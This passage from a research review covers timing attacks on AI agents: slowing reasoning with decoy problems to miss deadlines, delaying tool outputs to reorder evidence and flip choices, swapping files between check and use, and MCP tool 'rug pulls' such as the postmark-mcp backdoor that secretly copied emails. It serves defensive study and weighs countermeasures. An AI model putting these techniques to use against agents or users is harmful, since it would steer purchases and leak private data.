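The agent misses the fare when this total exceeds 60 seconds, which happens when *s* is greater than 5.8. The largest slowdown OverThink reports with images is a factor of 2.7, which would bring the total to 29 seconds, so the agent would still get the fare. The largest it reports for coding agents is a factor of 12.7, which would bring the total to 129 seconds and make the agent 69 seconds late.

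The agent has less time if it does not see the offer at once. If 20 of the 60 seconds have already passed, it fails at any slowdown factor above 3.8. Jobs with several steps are even more vulnerable to slowdowns. A booking that needs three such decisions normally takes 36 seconds, and if the attacker slows all three, the agent fails at any factor above 1.8.

The model cannot time its own reasoning, so the agent doesn't find out that the fare is gone until it checks a clock or tries to book.

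### Checking whether a deadline is real

An agent cannot ignore every deadline, because some short ones are real, such as those on one-time codes and CAPTCHAs. But it can check a deadline with a source the sender does not control. If an email warns that the user's web domain expires tonight, the agent can sign in to the user's domain registrar account from a saved address, instead of the link in the email, and look up the date.

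The deadline for a shop's own discount is harder to check because the shop alone sets it. The agent can return after the timer reaches zero to see if the offer remains, but it will lose the offer if the deadline was real. Opening the page in a fresh session is quicker. If the timer restarts, the deadline is suspicious, but a dishonest shop could keep the timer consistent across sessions.

No experiment seems to have tested such checks against false deadlines. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who gave agents a fixed written record of the user's criteria and an optional verification tool. Before buying, the agent could use the tool to explain why its search had been wide enough and to look for missing facts that might change its choice. In the shop with 2,112 products, this setup raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase from 0% to 80%. Similar advice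 in the prompt raised it to only 13.3%.

The procedure also made runs take 2.6 times as long. For the 60-second fare, the agent would need about 31 seconds instead of 12, which is still fast enough. If the attacker also slowed the reasoning by a factor of 2.7, the agent would need about 75 seconds and lose the fare.

Warnings about urgency take less time. Cuvin and colleagues added a warning whenever a page contained a dark pattern, and urgency then succeeded less than a fifth as often. However, the researchers supplied the correct warning every time, as a perfect detector would. When models had to find the dark patterns themselves, they recognised them in only 63% to 73% of tasks across all types of pattern. The urgency warning also told the agent to choose any other item without such a message, so an agent that followed it would reject a good offer with a genuine deadline.

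### Confirmation rules that urgency cannot waive

An operator can require the user's confirmation for every payment above a certain amount, whatever deadline the page shows. This rule is safest in the software that carries out the payment, because the model may fail to follow a rule that is only in the prompt.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, told agents to check the cart and the total before checkout and to stop if the price looked wrong. GPT-5.1 still consistently missed inflated totals and went on to checkout. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found that even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick reduced agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average. Both studies show that rules in a prompt are weak in general, but neither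 included a countdown, so they don't show that urgency makes those rules fail.

In tests by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask before accepting terms of service, and Operator also did so before creating an account or sharing a location. The other four agents, general-purpose models connected to a browser, had no such safeguard.

A confirmation step can pass the pressure on to the user, especially if the agent repeats the false deadline when it asks for approval. In DECEPTICON, people fell for urgency in 22.7% of the runs. Tang and colleagues found that people who supervised an agent tended to overlook everything on the page except the option it had selected. It would help if the agent told the user who set the deadline and whether it could verify that deadline.

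Waiting for a reply can also make the user miss a real offer, since few people will answer within 60 seconds. For purchases like this, the user can approve them in advance by setting a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. The payment software can then enforce those limits without waiting, and a countdown on the page cannot change them.

### Time and token budgets

An operator can limit the effect of a slowdown by capping the tokens in each response, the number of tool calls, and the total time and money for a task. A malicious tool server can get around a cap on each response by spreading the extra work over many calls, so Beyond Max Tokens recommends monitoring the whole job and comparing the agent's tool use with its normal behaviour.

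A monitor may be able to catch some attacks early. In the study of robots, certain words in the first 32 tokens of output predicted unusually long reasoning. The researchers used these words to find effective attacks quickly, but a monitor could look for the same words and stop the model. That would also interrupt some legitimate work on hard problems.

An attacker can force a hasty decision without announcing a false deadline, by using up the agent's time limit. Suppose the agent booking the fare has 30 seconds for the whole job, and a decoy problem takes 25 of them. The agent then has 5 seconds to check the price, the dates and the user's instructions.

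The evidence on how much a tight limit harms an agent is mixed. With all eight steering methods that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. In DECEPTICON, by contrast, raising the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model, from 256 to 16,384 reasoning tokens increased the success rate of dark patterns from about 38% to 71%. However, the model completed only 16.4% of its tasks with 256 tokens, so it may sometimes have seemed resistant because it didn't get far enough. Both experiments varied the amount of reasoning, not the time available, and neither reports the effect on urgency tactics separately.

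The operator must decide what happens when the agent's time budget runs out. For a purchase or other action that is hard to undo, the safer default is to stop and tell the user. An attacker can still make the agent miss the purchase, but cannot use the time limit to push through an unchecked payment. Stopping is a poor default when inaction causes harm, as with a bill due today. In that case, the operator can start the job earlier and reserve part of the budget for the final check, so the agent cannot spend it all reading untrusted pages.

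## Delaying true tool outputs to change a decision

An agent often calls several tools at once and reads the answers as they arrive. An agent choosing a backup provider, for example, might ask one tool about reliability, another about risk and a third about cost. An attacker who controls the path between the tools and the agent can delay one answer by a fraction of a second. All three answers still arrive unaltered, but in a different order, which can make the agent choose a different provider. Vashagh (2026) tested four models against this attack in *ChronosAttack*.

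### How a delay changes the order

Each tool output *i* has a natural arrival time *t*ᵢ. The attacker can add a delay δᵢ to it, so the new arrival time is

*t*′ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + δᵢ, where 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

Here ε is the longest delay the attacker can impose. Because δᵢ cannot be negative, the attacker cannot make an output arrive early. The attacker also cannot change, add, remove or duplicate outputs, and Vashagh compared hashes of the outputs to confirm that they stayed the same. Someone who runs a proxy, a message queue or the software that schedules tool calls could delay outputs this way, even if the messages are encrypted and signed.

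In the cloud-backup scenario, the agent chose among three providers, A, B and C, and the attacker wanted it to choose A. The reliability output normally arrived first, then risk, then cost. Vashagh delayed reliability by 136 milliseconds, the smallest delay that would put it at least 1 millisecond behind cost, which implies that cost normally arrived 135 milliseconds after reliability. The new order was risk, cost, reliability.

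The agent read the three outputs one at a time, and could form a provisional choice after each and revise it later. Unlike the trading agent in the earlier example, it made its final choice only after reading all the evidence. Vashagh also instructed it to weigh all the evidence together and not to treat an output's position as a sign of its importance.

Vashagh measured success with the target-selection rate, which is the attack success rate for a choice among fixed options:

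TSR(π) = (1/*N*) × Σ 𝟙[*D*ᵣ = A]

Here π is the order of the outputs, *N* is the number of runs, and *D*ᵣ is the agent's final choice in run *r*. The bracketed term is 1 if that choice is A and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol chose A in 0 of 30 runs in the natural order and in 25 of 30 (83.3%) when the reliability output was delayed.

### Results for the four models

In the other scenario, the agent chose a shipping partner. Without a delay, the tool outputs arrived in the order delivery, claims, price. Delaying the delivery output by 66 milliseconds put claims first. The table shows how often each agent chose the attacker's target, based on 30 runs per figure.

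| Model | Cloud, natural order | Cloud, delayed | Shipping, natural order | Shipping, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The delay pushed Gemini away from the target, provider A. Gemini chose A in all 20 control runs in which Vashagh supplied the three outputs together. Delaying the reliability output would therefore have hurt an attacker trying to sell provider A and helped one working for a competitor.

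Vashagh found the two delayed orders by experimenting on GPT-5.6 Sol and then used them unchanged on the other models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures therefore show what an attacker can do after testing orders on the target model. The other figures show how well the orders transfer, and may understate what an attacker could do with an order chosen for each model. Because nobody selected these orders for their effect on Gemini or Claude, the large swings in those two models are better evidence that sensitivity to order is common.

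In a further experiment, Vashagh varied the number of inversions, or pairs of outputs that arrive in the reverse of their natural order, with 15 runs per condition. The delayed cloud order above has two inversions, because reliability falls behind both risk and cost, and the delayed shipping order has one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one inversion raised the cloud rate from 0% to 93.3%, and two produced the same rate. In shipping, one inversion raised the rate from 6.7% to 86.7%, but two raised it only to 60%. The single inversions required delays of at most 66 milliseconds. The effect of a delay depends on the order it produces, so a longer delay is not necessarily a stronger attack.

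Testing only one order of tool outputs can mislead. In the shipping scenario, Gemini chose the target in 93.3% of runs after one inversion but in 6.7% after two, so it would have seemed robust in a test that used only the single inversion.

This experiment also repeated the natural order, which shows roughly how much the rates vary by chance. Claude chose the target in 26.7% of these cloud runs, compared with 46.7% in the main experiment. DeepSeek chose it in 33.3% of the shipping runs, compared with 13.3% in the main experiment. DeepSeek's changes in the table are two extra runs out of 30 in each scenario, so they could easily be noise.

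### When the model reads everything at once

An agent that reads outputs one by one may stick with its provisional choices because they stay in its context. To test whether the effect depends on this, Vashagh put all three outputs into a single model call and changed only their order in the text, with ten runs per condition.

The order of tool outputs alone can change a decision, even when the model has no earlier choice to defend. In the cloud scenario, Claude went from choosing A in none of the runs to all ten. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 10% to 60% and DeepSeek from 0% to 50%, while Gemini chose A every time in both orders. Changes were mostly smaller in the shipping scenario, where GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0% to 20%, DeepSeek from 0% to 10% and Gemini from 60% to 90%, while Claude stayed at 0%.

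It still matters whether a model reads the outputs in sequence or all at once. Gemini's collapse in the cloud scenario disappeared when it read everything at once, but DeepSeek, which had looked stable, then moved by 50 points. These figures are rough because each condition had ten runs, but they suggest that a model tested one way may behave differently when the software delivers outputs another way.

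Developers can't rely on waiting for all the outputs if their software then lists them in the order they arrived, because an attacker who delays one can still change the text the model reads.

### Waiting for every output and fixing the order

Vashagh's simpler defence, causal barrier synchronisation, hides the arrival order from the model. The software identifies which tool calls belong to the same decision and holds their outputs until the last one arrives. It then puts them in an order the operator set in advance, such as reliability, then risk, then cost, and gives them all to the model together. The model therefore receives the same text however the attacker spaces the arrivals.

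In 15 runs per scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose the target. Gemini chose it every time, as it had in the control runs. DeepSeek chose it in 20% of the cloud runs and 26.7% of the shipping runs, slightly more often than under attack, probably by chance again. These rates reflect what the models prefer when they read the outputs in that order, and the attacker can no longer influence the rates by reordering the outputs.

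But the model still has to read the outputs in some order, and its answer may depend on the order the operator picked. In the single-call test, Claude never chose provider A with one order and always chose it with another. An operator who fixes either order has in effect decided the contract for a reason unrelated to the providers. Outsiders should also be unable to influence the order. If the software sorted outputs alphabetically by tool name, a tool's provider could choose a name that put its output in a favorable position.

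Putting outputs in a fixed order by tool works when the outputs are independent, as in both of Vashagh's scenarios, but it can fail when one output replaces another. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent negotiates a purchase and an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement at $42. On tasks of this kind, nine agents averaged 40.2 out of 100 on a score that combines their responses with the final outcome. For such outputs, the software needs to sort by the time each one was true, preferably using a signed timestamp from the tool.

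Waiting for all the tool outputs delays each decision until the slowest tool finishes, but it may not make the decisions worse. Zeng and colleagues also had each agent split tasks among subagents, which are copies of the model working in parallel. On average, the agents completed 29.7% of tasks when all the results came back together and 26.0% when they came back one at a time. All nine agents did better with the results together, and eight of them also used fewer tokens. In one failed run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still had a required plan to deliver, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. The experiment had no attacker. The subagents also redid their work in each condition, so variation in that work, rather than timing, may explain some of the difference.

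An attacker who can delay an output indefinitely can also keep an agent that has no time limit from ever deciding. If the agent has a limit, the attacker can hold the output until the limit has passed, which has the same effect as deleting it. Vashagh's experiments do not cover these attacks because the attacker could impose only short, bounded delays. If an output has not arrived by the limit, the agent should usually stop and report which one is missing, as it should when its time budget runs out.

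### Voting over every possible order

Vashagh's other defence checks whether the order matters before it accepts an answer. It also waits for all the outputs, but then runs the model once for each possible order. Three outputs have six orders, so the model makes six independent choices, and each counts as one vote. If at least four votes go to the same candidate, the software returns that candidate. Otherwise it abstains.

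Vashagh repeated the procedure ten times for each model and scenario. In the cloud scenario, Claude's votes split three to three between providers A and B every time, so the software always abstained. Abstaining is much more useful to an operator than a confident answer from one fixed order, because it shows that the model has no stable preference. GPT-5.6 Sol never returned the target in either scenario, and DeepSeek returned it once, in the shipping scenario.

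A fixed order can hide how much a model's choice depends on that order, and Gemini is the clearest example. In shipping, it chose the target in all 15 runs with the fixed order. Under the voting rule, it returned a different candidate in eight of ten trials and abstained in the other two. Fixing the order prevented the attacker from changing it, but also consistently produced a choice that Gemini rejected in most other orders.

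The drawback is cost. With *n* outputs, the number of orders is *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, which grows very quickly:

| Tool outputs | Orders to test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 6 | 720 |
| 8 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |

The calls can run at the same time, so the wait need not grow as fast as the cost, but even five tools would need 120 calls to test every order for one decision. An operator could instead test a random sample of orders, or rotate the list, moving the first output to the end each time so that every output appears once in every position. Rotating five outputs would need only five calls, though most neighbouring outputs would stay next to each other in the same sequence. Nobody seems to have tested either shortcut against delayed outputs.

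Checking every order of two items takes only two queries. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, studied models that compare two answers and return a probability for each. Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels any preference for a position.

### Why some decisions depend on order

The size of these effects is surprising because several other studies find that order has little effect on recent models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions, and the document containing the answer among 20 documents. Position had less effect on larger models, and almost none on models that reason at length before answering. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer choices on a law school admission test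 changed only 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by 2026 language models, beyond the changes expected by chance, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024.

The most likely explanation is that order matters most when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. The exam questions and multiple-choice questions have one right answer, and a capable model usually finds it wherever it appears. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured the effect of difficulty by asking models which of two school texts was easier to understand. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders 96% of the time when human ratings put the texts far apart, but only 66% of the time for the closest pairs. Order can also affect stronger models when the judgement is hard. In *Tampered ML* (2026),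 models compared an original research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among those whose choices visibly depended on the order.

Claude's three-to-three split in the cloud scenario fits this explanation, since it suggests that the model judged A and B to be nearly equal. If so, an attacker could use delays to change a close decision but might not be able to make the model choose a clearly worse product. Vashagh's experiments cannot settle this, because A is only the attacker's target and was not shown to be the worse choice. They show that delays change decisions, but they do not measure how much a user would lose.

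Models also differ in which position they prefer. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports almost no position bias for DeepSeek V4 Flash and a strong preference for the later of two answers for Claude Haiku 4.5. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on hotel bookings. Five, all small or weak, chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 responded to features such as price and quality. An attacker therefore needs to know which model the agent uses, or find out by experiment.

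The order in which offers arrive can affect an agent's choice more than their position in a list. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents searched for businesses, requested offers and paid for one. The frontier models showed little preference for any position in the search results. Yet across all the models tested, agents accepted the first offer to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Some never waited to compare offers. No one manipulated the timing in that experiment, but an intermediary could profit from this habit by holding back competitors' offers. Putting the offers in a fixed order would help only if the agent waited for them.

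### How far the evidence reaches

ChronosAttack covers two invented decisions, each with three tools and three options. Real agents may call dozens of tools, and some of those calls depend on earlier answers. More outputs might dilute the effect of each one, or give the attacker more orderings to choose from. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) hints at the second possibility, because it found that models preferred early positions more strongly in long lists of up to 160 options. However, those lists contained options to choose from, not evidence about them. Vashagh did not attack a production system, where network faults and retries also affect the order in which outputs arrive. No independent replication appears to have been published.

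The closest related work studies late outputs without an attacker. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three tasks at once and delayed the tools' answers, so that a good agent would work on one task while waiting for another. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed every task in only 38% of these sets. A common mistake was to continue a task before the result it depended on had come back. This is a cruder weakness than sensitivity to order, and an attacker who can delay outputs could also provoke it, although these models are now old.

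Many agents already have part of the defence. When Claude makes several tool calls in one turn, Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* requires developers to return all the results together in the next message. The sample code lists them in the order Claude made the calls, so delaying a result does not change its position. A developer who adds each result to the message as it arrives would recreate the conditions of Vashagh's single-call test.

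Other designs save time by not waiting for tool results. Google's Gemini Live API, an interface for voice agents, lets the conversation continue while tools run so the user isn't left in silence. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes this as the default for all tool calls. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes agents that observe, reason and act at the same time, and warns that inputs that arrive mid-computation may change what the agent does. Such an agent can still chat or gather information as results come in, and wait for all of them only before it makes a payment or another decision that is hard to reverse.

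Delays of 66 or 136 milliseconds are well within the ordinary variation of networks and servers. A monitor for unusually slow tools would probably miss them, and heavy load could cause the same reordering without an attacker. An operator can therefore check for the problem without simulating an attack, by replaying an agent's past decisions with the same tool outputs in a different order and counting how many decisions change.

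## Files, accounts and tools that change after they have been checked

An agent can act on something that has changed since it was checked, even when every tool output arrives promptly and in the right order. The output describes a file or an account as it was when the tool read it, and other people can edit the file or spend the money before the agent's next step. The time between the check and the action is a second or two when an agent reads a file and then sends it, but it can be weeks when a user approves a tool once and the tool's provider later changes it.

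### A file swapped between two tool calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a draft report in a shared folder and email it to a supplier if it contains no client names. The agent's file tool returns the text, which contains no names. While the model takes almost two seconds to decide on its next step, someone else with access to the folder replaces the file with a version that has the same name but includes the full client list. The agent then tells its email tool to attach the file. The tool opens the file by name, so it sends the new version.

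This is the same TOCTOU flaw as in the old Unix example, but here the gap between check and use is the model's thinking time. Both tools worked correctly, the model judged the text correctly, and the file contained no instruction to the agent. The swap succeeded because the email tool looked the file up again. If the agent had sent the text it had already read, the supplier would have received the harmless version.

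The same thing can happen without an attacker. An agent that finds €1,200 in an account may try to transfer €900 just after another payment has taken out €500.

### How often agents check first and act later

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this flaw, from the tasks in AgentDojo. Those tasks take place in a simulated bank, travel service, office workspace and Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers started with 97 tasks and kept 66. They removed tasks that test prompt injection and tasks that need fewer than two tool calls, because checking something and then using it takes at least two.

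Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls that completes it. The researchers checked these sequences by hand and labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. They found 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable. When GPT-4o planned the tasks itself, 55 of its plans were vulnerable too.

These labels mark possible flaws, not successful attacks. Nobody changed a file or a balance while the agent was working, so the experiment has no attack success rate. The labels also don't reflect whether an outsider could make the change or how much harm it would do. For example, an attacker would need write access to the shared folder to swap the report. A high count is not surprising, because most useful office tasks involve reading something before acting on it.

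In the Slack tasks, the gap between the two vulnerable calls averaged 1.70 seconds. All the results come from GPT-4o, an old model that does not reason at length before it acts. A reasoning model would probably leave a longer gap, and an attacker might lengthen it further with the decoy problems described earlier, though nobody seems to have tried this combination.

### Three defences against short gaps

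Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, one applied before the agent plans, one while it plans, and one when it calls a tool.

**Prompt rewriting** changes the user's request before the agent sees it. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable. The researchers suggest the effect was small because the original requests were explicit and left little room for a different plan. Rewriting also cannot help much when no tool checks and acts in one step, because the agent must still make two calls.

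**State integrity monitoring** watches for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o first read the descriptions of all the tools and labelled every ordered pair that could form a check followed by a use. While the agent works, the monitor compares the agent's calls with this list and can stop a call and alert the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences but only 14% of those the agent produced.

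The monitor raised few false alarms. Its AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, was 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's own. For a detector that answers only yes or no, this score is the average of the share of vulnerable sequences it flags and the share of safe ones it doesn't. The figures therefore imply that the monitor flagged almost none of the safe sequences, though there were only about ten. It missed so many vulnerable ones because it used only the tool descriptions, while the human labellers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

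**Tool fusing** replaces a risky pair of calls with a single tool that performs both, without a model step between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. An unrelated change at a random moment is about 24 times less likely to fall within the shorter gap. An attacker who can see the first call has a better chance, because a program can react in 0.07 seconds. Because a gap remains, fused tools are not strictly atomic, or indivisible, although Lilienthal and Hong describe them that way.

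Fusing can also close the gap between the wrong pair of calls. In one logged run, the user asked the agent to find the channel where Alice had asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The agent listed the channels, read the messages in four of them and chose one. The monitor had paired listing channels with sending a message, so the software replaced the final call with a tool that listed the channels again and immediately posted the reply. But the agent had chosen the channel based on Alice's message, which it had read before the model spent another 0.8 seconds preparing the reply. If Alice had deleted her question in that time, the fused tool would presumably have posted the reply anyway.

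With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is puzzling because a hand count found that 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. It probably includes only the flaws that the monitor caught, since the monitor's 14% detection rate also comes to about eight tasks. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs, and the fall is weak evidence of how many remained.

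A more reliable remedy is to have the service that holds the data do the check. A bank can accept a transfer only if the balance stays above a certain amount, and test that condition in the same transaction. Many databases let a program send the version number of the record it read along with its change, and refuse the change if the record now has a newer number. The agent then has to read the record again and reconsider. For the report in the shared folder, the email tool could attach the exact copy that the agent read. These remedies work however long the model thinks, but only where the service or tool supports them.

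### Tools that change after a user approves them

Tools can also change. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Under MCP, a program called a server offers one or more tools. The server may run on the user's computer or on the provider's. The agent's software, called the client, asks the server for a list of its tools and receives a definition of each, giving the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model reads these definitions to decide which tool to call. The client may ask the user to approve a tool before the agent first uses it.

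In a rug pull, the provider offers a harmless tool, waits for users to approve it, and then changes it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider alters its code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The provider leaves the version number at 1.0, so the client doesn't ask the user to approve the tool again.

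The user approved one version of the tool, but the client typically stores the approval under the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the tool changes. The shared-folder example has the same flaw, because the file kept its name when its contents changed. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a similar weakness in how clients trust servers. MCP does not require a server to prove its identity or the integrity of its content cryptographically, so the client relies on the server's web address or its location on the user's computer.

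A provider can change either the tool's description or its code. A new description can contain instructions to the model, a form of prompt injection that arrives after the review. The developer site DZone reports that Microsoft's security team described such a case in June 2026, in which each call stayed within normal limits while the altered description redirected the agent. If the provider changes only the code, no suspicious text reaches the model.

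Users may receive the new version without installing anything. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Protocol* that two common commands for starting MCP servers, npx and uvx, can download a fresh copy each time. A user who approved one copy on Monday may therefore be running a different one on Friday. If the server runs on the provider's computer, the user has no download to inspect.

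Song and colleagues also tested how carefully public catalogues check new servers by submitting a test server, with no working malicious function, to three popular catalogues. All three accepted it. They did not test a rug pull separately, because they reasoned that once a provider has changed its server, it works like any other malicious server. Their other attacks succeeded about 66% of the time on average across five models. This rate gives a rough idea of how often an attack might succeed after a description is changed, but it does not measure how often users or clients would notice the change.

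### The postmark-mcp package

The best-documented case involved an email tool called postmark-mcp. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company published a copy of its MCP server under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark, the company had not published its own server there, and the developer built up trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. (This was a hidden function in ordinary code, not a behaviour trained into a model.)

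The security company Koi, which found the backdoor, traced it to a single line of code that added the developer as a hidden recipient of every email the agent sent. The messages still arrived and the tool reported success, so neither the model nor the user saw anything wrong. Koi described the tool as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Koi's account suggests that the tool had become a trusted part of people's daily work, but the dates suggest that it was very new. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), listed the package on 26 September. The developer needed only two days, a series of harmless versions and a name that people already associated with a real company.

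The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed 20% were in active use, and assumed this meant 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. One organisation may download a package many times, so 300 could easily be too high.

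The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies people had already installed could keep sending emails to the hidden recipient. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

No later attack of this kind appears to have been documented as thoroughly. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, looked for confirmed rug pulls against working MCP systems with named victims and had found none by April 2026, perhaps partly because they are hard to notice. In the postmark-mcp case, the evidence was in the package's code and in the headers of emails already sent.

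### Signed definitions and fixed hashes

Bhatt and colleagues designed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP, to tie a user's approval to one version of a tool. The provider writes a definition that includes the tool's name, description, inputs, version number and required permissions, then signs it with a private key. The client uses the matching public key to check who signed the definition and whether anyone has altered it since.

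When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version number and a hash of the definition:

*h* = H(name, description, inputs, version, permissions)

Here H is the hash function. The next time the client receives the definition, it recalculates the hash and compares it with the earlier one. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, the client reports possible tampering and prompts the user to approve the tool again. It also prompts the user to approve any new version. If the server offers an older version than the one the user approved, the operator's policy determines whether the client allows it.

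Accepting only a definition that matches an approved hash is called definition pinning. It would catch a provider who slips new instructions into a tool's description, but the hash does not depend on what the code does when it runs. The backdoor in postmark-mcp did not require any change to the tool's name, description or inputs. Koi reported that only the added line had changed, so a hash that left out the version number would have stayed the same. If the provider had updated the version number honestly, ETDI would have required a new approval, but the request would have shown the user the same harmless description as before.

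A signature doesn't solve this problem either, because the attacker in a rug pull is often the provider, who can sign any definition. A signature can still stop an intruder who takes over a server but doesn't have the provider's key.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that the definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. The hash would reveal a change in the form of those messages. A server that keeps the same form but sends an extra copy of each email would still pass the check.

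What a fixed hash protects therefore depends on what it covers and where the code runs:

| What the provider changes | Hash of the definition | Hash of the whole package |
|---|---|---|
| Description or inputs | Detects the change | Detects the change if the definition is in the package |
| Code in a package on the user's computer | Misses it if the definition stays the same | Detects the change |
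| Code on the provider's own server | Misses it if the definition stays the same | Cannot be checked from outside |

A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor while they stayed on that version, but would also have missed any later security fixes. Pinning only postpones the decision whether to update, and someone still has to inspect the new code before accepting it.

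ETDI's permission checks could help where its hashes do not. If the client's operating system or sandbox blocked "Daily Wallpaper" from opening the documents folder, the altered code could not read the files. Permission checks work less well for an email tool, which needs permission to send email and can misuse it. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest checking each call against a policy based on the user, the time and earlier actions. Such a policy could limit which recipients the agent may write to, but postmark-mcp added its recipient after the agent had made a normal call.

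The paper presents a design and demonstration code but does not measure how well the design stops attacks. It also acknowledges practical drawbacks, such as slower calls, key management and repeated requests for approval. Those requests could themselves weaken security. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes an ordinary update in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions. All three produce alerts, and their hashes look no different from those of a rug pull. In interviews, Song and colleagues found that users had grown tired of security warnings and become less sensitive to them, so some may approve a malicious change along with the harmless ones.

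### What MCP and its clients do about changes

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification dated 28 July 2026, states that a server's set of tools may change over time. The specification does not require the client to ask for approval again after a change. A server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, but a malicious provider has no reason to do so. Providers are also not required to sign their tool definitions or publish hashes.

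The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse any tool call, and that clients should show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. Showing the inputs would catch some attacks in which a changed description makes the agent send private data to the tool. It would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the inputs shown to the user would have been correct.

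The July revision also requires servers to specify how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh. The specification's example is five minutes (300,000 milliseconds). The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as a way to reduce repeated requests, not as a security measure. A client that follows it will keep the old definitions for a while and then load the new ones, whatever they contain.

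Several groups want to add stronger checks. One proposal for MCP, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. It was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and was not on the official list of accepted and final proposals in October. MCP Hangar, a project that makes software for controlling MCP servers, designed its own check without waiting for the proposal. An administrator must approve each new hash. The developers rejected the easier option of automatically trusting the first hash the software receives. A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, proposes signed definitions and a way to detect rug pulls.

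Clients differ in what they do in the meantime. ChatGPT keeps a reviewed copy of the tool definitions for apps in its public directory. When the developer jbrodriguez complained that a new description was not showing up, a reply in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* said that changes to names, descriptions or inputs need a new version and another review. Apps that a company adds for its own staff work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the company's administrators are responsible for checking that a server is safe before they publish it, and they can refresh its list of tools later.

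A reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains that ChatGPT locks an app's list of tools when the developer submits the app, but still sends the actual calls to the developer's live server. This gives ChatGPT good protection against altered tool descriptions, but not against altered behaviour, because the developer can change the code on that server at any time without changing the reviewed definitions.

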